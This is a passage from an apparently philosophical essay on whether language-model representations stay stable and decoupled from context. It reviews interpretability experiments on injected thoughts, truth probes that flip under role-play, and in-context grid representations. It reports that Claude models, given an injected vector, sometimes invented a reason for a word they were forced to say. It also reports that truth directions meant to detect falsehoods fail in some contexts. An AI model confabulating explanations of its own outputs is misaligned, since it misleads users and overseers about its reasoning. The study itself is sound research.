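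To test whether the difference depended only on "aquariums" appearing in a positive or a negative phrase, the researchers used prompts in which the user says they often, or don't often, think about aquariums. With these prompts, the difference became much smaller or disappeared. Promising the model a reward if it thought about aquariums worked about as well as telling it to, but promising a reward if the *user* thought about them did not.

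These results resemble Coulter's experiment, in which rats earned rewards by activating the pattern for a distant place. But the rats couldn't see that place, whereas the word "aquariums" was still in the model's input. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* suggests a fairly simple explanation, in which the instruction marks the word as worth attending to and attention carries it forward. If so, the model keeps retrieving the word from its input, and its state is independent of the sentence it is writing but not of the instruction.

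We could test this by blocking attention to the instruction halfway through the sentence. If the state for "aquariums" lasted to the end, the model would have to be passing it along through its own activity. We would also need a task that depends on the state, such as asking the model afterwards what it had been thinking about, with the instruction still blocked.

Another experiment in the same work comes closer to separating a state from the text. The researchers asked Claude what word came to mind when it read a sentence, but forced it to answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say this, Claude normally replied that it was an accident. The researchers then injected a vector for "bread" into the model's activity at the earlier sentence. Opus 4 and 4.1 in particular became more likely to accept the word as intended, and sometimes invented a reason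 for it. The researchers also injected a different word as a control, and found that injecting "bread" after the forced answer had no similar effect.

The text was identical with and without the injection, so a model that only reread the text would have answered the same way each time. The model's answers differed, so they must have depended partly on the stored activity. This is good evidence that earlier states can influence an answer in ways the text alone doesn't, although the experimenters had to insert the conflicting state themselves.

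### Does "true" stay true?

Independence from context is a separate matter. Researchers often find that a concept corresponds to a *direction* in a model's activity, so that moving the activity in that direction makes the concept more strongly present. The rhyme vectors are an example, and they also worked on first lines that Maar and colleagues hadn't used to make them. A direction for truth would be more useful, because it might reveal when a model says something it registers as false.

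Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, tested how stable such directions are. They asked Gemma 3 27B yes-or-no questions, supplied both answers in turn, and trained a probe to tell from the model's activity which answer was true. They summed the results into a margin:

**margin = sum over questions of (probe's score for the true answer − probe's score for the false answer)**

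For example, if the probe gives the true answer to one question a score of 3 and the false answer −2, that question adds 5 to the margin. If the scores later change to −1 and 2, it subtracts 3. A negative total means the probe scores false answers higher than true ones overall.

In the simplest test, the user announces that it is "opposite day" and a few examples follow. For a probe trained without this prompt, the margin shrank after the announcement and became negative after the examples. The probe's direction had apparently tracked the answer the model was supposed to give, which is normally the true one. Lampinen and colleagues then added opposite-day examples to the training data to find a direction that tracked truth in both situations.

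Even this improved direction changed during longer conversations. In one, the model seemed to discuss its own consciousness, and in another it came to describe itself as a god while talking about chakras, the energy centres of some spiritual traditions. The margin for general questions stayed roughly the same, but it became negative for questions about the topic of the conversation. The model's answers show a similar pattern. These are the percentages that were correct:

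| Questions | No conversation | Opposite day | Consciousness conversation | Chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0 | 11.8 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| The model's identity | 90.0 | 26.7 | 86.7 | 63.3 |
| Consciousness | 86.4 | 45.5 | 36.4 | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8 | not tested | not tested | 0 |

The direction's meaning may not have changed. A friend who joins a cult and comes to believe in chakras still means the same thing by "true", but now applies it to something false. The stable margin for general questions supports this reading, since we'd expect a change of meaning to affect those questions too.

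But a third reading fits the results better. The direction may track what is true *according to the character the model is playing*. When Lampinen and colleagues used a script in which two language models argue about whether they are conscious, the margin swung back and forth with the speaker. Science-fiction stories, which are openly fictional, had much less effect. On this reading, the content is constant but depends on context, as the content of "to my left" does. Lampinen and colleagues also favour a role-play explanation, though they tested only a few conversations.

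The change was somewhat smaller in the version of Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters, and slight in the one with 4 billion. More capable models may therefore depend more on context, as we'd expect if larger models are better at adapting to what they read.

### The same push in different surroundings

A direction's effects can also change while its meaning stays the same. Lampinen and colleagues found that pushing the model's activity in the same direction could have opposite effects on its answers at different points in a conversation.

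In *Did I See It or Think It?*, Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026) varied the surroundings more systematically. They used models that take images as well as text, told each model that an experimenter might inject a thought, and asked what it could see and whether it noticed a thought. They then added directions for 150 concepts, such as "airplane". With a blank grey image, Gemma 3 27B reported an injected thought in 44.7 per cent of trials. In 34.7 per cent, it also named the right concept without claiming to see it. Without any injection, it reported a thought in 3 of 972 trials. None of the other five models clearly named the concept more often than we'd expect if injecting it had simply made them more likely to mention it.

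Gemma's 34.7 per cent fell to 2.7 per cent when the image showed some other object, although the injection was the same. Gemma gave the exact word in 31.3 per cent of trials when asked about injected thoughts, but in 3.3 per cent when asked for the first word that came to mind. It claimed to *see* the concept in 22.7 per cent of trials, and doubling the strength of the injection raised this to 51 per cent.

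However, different effects don't always mean a different role, and Sterelny counts a variety of effects in a representation's favour. To say that a direction has kept its role, we have to specify what it should do in each situation. An airplane direction should presumably make the model say "airplane" when someone asks what the model is thinking about, whatever is in the picture. By this standard, the direction's role depends heavily on the picture.

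### Words on a grid

A few pages of examples can temporarily change how a model represents a word in relation to other words. *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers assigned ordinary words to the points of a grid, a ring or a honeycomb. They gave Llama 3.1 8B a long list of words produced by moving between neighbouring points. They never showed the model the layout, but the arrangement of its vectors for the words changed to match it.

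One measure of this is *Dirichlet energy*, which adds up the squared distances between neighbours. Suppose three words in a row have the positions 0, 6 and 1 on a line. The energy is 6² + 5² = 61. If the positions become 0, 1 and 2, it falls to 1² + 1² = 2. The energy would also fall if all the words moved to the same point, so researchers also check whether words that are far apart on the grid have vectors that are far apart.

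*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) repeated the result but found that models often couldn't use the new arrangement flexibly in another task. In those cases, the arrangement was more like the pressure sensors whose layout no other device used. But according to *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026), a few worked examples can get models to use it. An example might pair "lime" with "fig" because "fig" is two steps to its right. So whether a model uses a structure can depend on context.

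This flexibility makes the model's states less context independent, but it isn't necessarily a defect. If "apple" temporarily means a point on a grid, a model that could represent it only as a fruit would do worse. Cussins made a similar point about his concept of a judge, which he had to reconsider when he heard about the young Frenchwoman.

### Scoring a direction

These results fit Smith's claim that complete independence from context is never reached, and they suggest that what models do have comes in degrees. To compare two directions, we could calculate the share of contexts in which each one keeps both its meaning and its causal role:

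**score = contexts in which both hold ÷ contexts tested**

Suppose we test a truth direction in eight contexts. We say that it keeps its meaning if a probe sorts at least 80 per cent of answers correctly. We say that it keeps its role if pushing the activity that way makes the model accept a statement as true at least 20 percentage points more often than a random push of the same size does. The figures are invented:

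| Context | Sorted correctly (%) | Effect of the push (points) | Meaning kept | Role kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 97 | +45 | yes | yes |
| The same questions, reworded | 94 | +41 | yes | yes |
| The same questions in French | 88 | +30 | yes | yes |
| History questions | 91 | +12 | yes | no |
| Legal questions | 72 | +33 | no | yes |
| Science questions after a long talk about cooking | 93 | +38 | yes | yes |
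| Science questions after a role-play | 90 | +35 | yes | yes |
| Questions about the role-play's topic | 20 | −25 | no | no |

The direction keeps its meaning in six of the eight contexts and its role in six, but it keeps both in only five, so its score is 5/8, or about 0.63. We couldn't have calculated this from the two totals alone, because the number of contexts in which both hold could be anywhere from four to six. Lampinen and colleagues' data provide only the half of such a score that concerns meaning, since they couldn't directly check the causal role of the direction they measured.

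Like Cussins's PD ratio, the score depends on what we include. If a user who likes role-play asks about the topic in role-play 30 per cent of the time and in each of the other contexts 10 per cent of the time, the weighted score is 0.5. The unweighted score is also 0.5 if we require the probe to sort 90 per cent correctly, because it then fails on the French questions.

The score also doesn't distinguish the history questions from the role-play questions, although the push had a weaker effect in one case and the opposite effect in the other. That difference matters a great deal to anyone using the direction to detect falsehoods. We also can't tell from the score whether the model has changed what the direction means or has become wrong about the topic, as in the case of the friend who joins a cult.

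A high score wouldn't show that the direction is about the world or that it is independent of the text. A direction might pass in all eight contexts and still depend at every step on words in the input. Recognising Anna at the beach and in the office was likewise independent of context but dependent on a trigger.

### Do the philosophers' verdicts rest on decoupling?

Philosophers who conclude that language models represent the world mostly don't appeal to decoupling. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) argues that there is strong evidence for such representations on several leading theories, which have requirements such as that a state carry information, share a structure with its target or result from a process of selection. Coelho Mollo and Millière don't mention decoupling in their two conditions either. They discuss absent things only to show that a lack of direct contact with uranium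 needn't stop a model from representing it.

Their conditions may therefore be too permissive. In a comment on Coelho Mollo and Millière's summary of their argument, Wojciech Kryszak points out that engineers also choose the internal states of an ordinary automatic controller because those states guide successful behaviour. The thermostat's strip seems to qualify too, since its designer chose it for the information its bend carries. Requiring decouplability would exclude the strip, but then evidence about fine-tuning wouldn't be enough to show that a language model's internal states are representations.

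Those who reach the opposite conclusion usually argue that models have too *little* contact with the world. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) calls models anti-representationalist because only the people who write the training text and give feedback connect them to the facts. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) says that if meaning is purely reference, models' representations are meaningless unless something indirectly supplies the reference. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, agrees with Coelho Mollo and Millière about which kind of grounding matters, but argues that the problem remains unsolved. *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* objects instead that words need a speaker's intentions to fix their meaning, and that models have no intentions. This objection concerns what models write, so it doesn't directly show that their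 internal states represent nothing.

Showing that a model's state can survive without its target would not satisfy any of these critics, because they doubt that the state was ever connected to the target. Decouplability matters more to someone who accepts an account like Gładziejewski's, which requires it in addition to a shared structure. That person would mainly want to know whether the Othello network's inner board could still guide its next move if the experimenters blocked the network's access to the list of moves.
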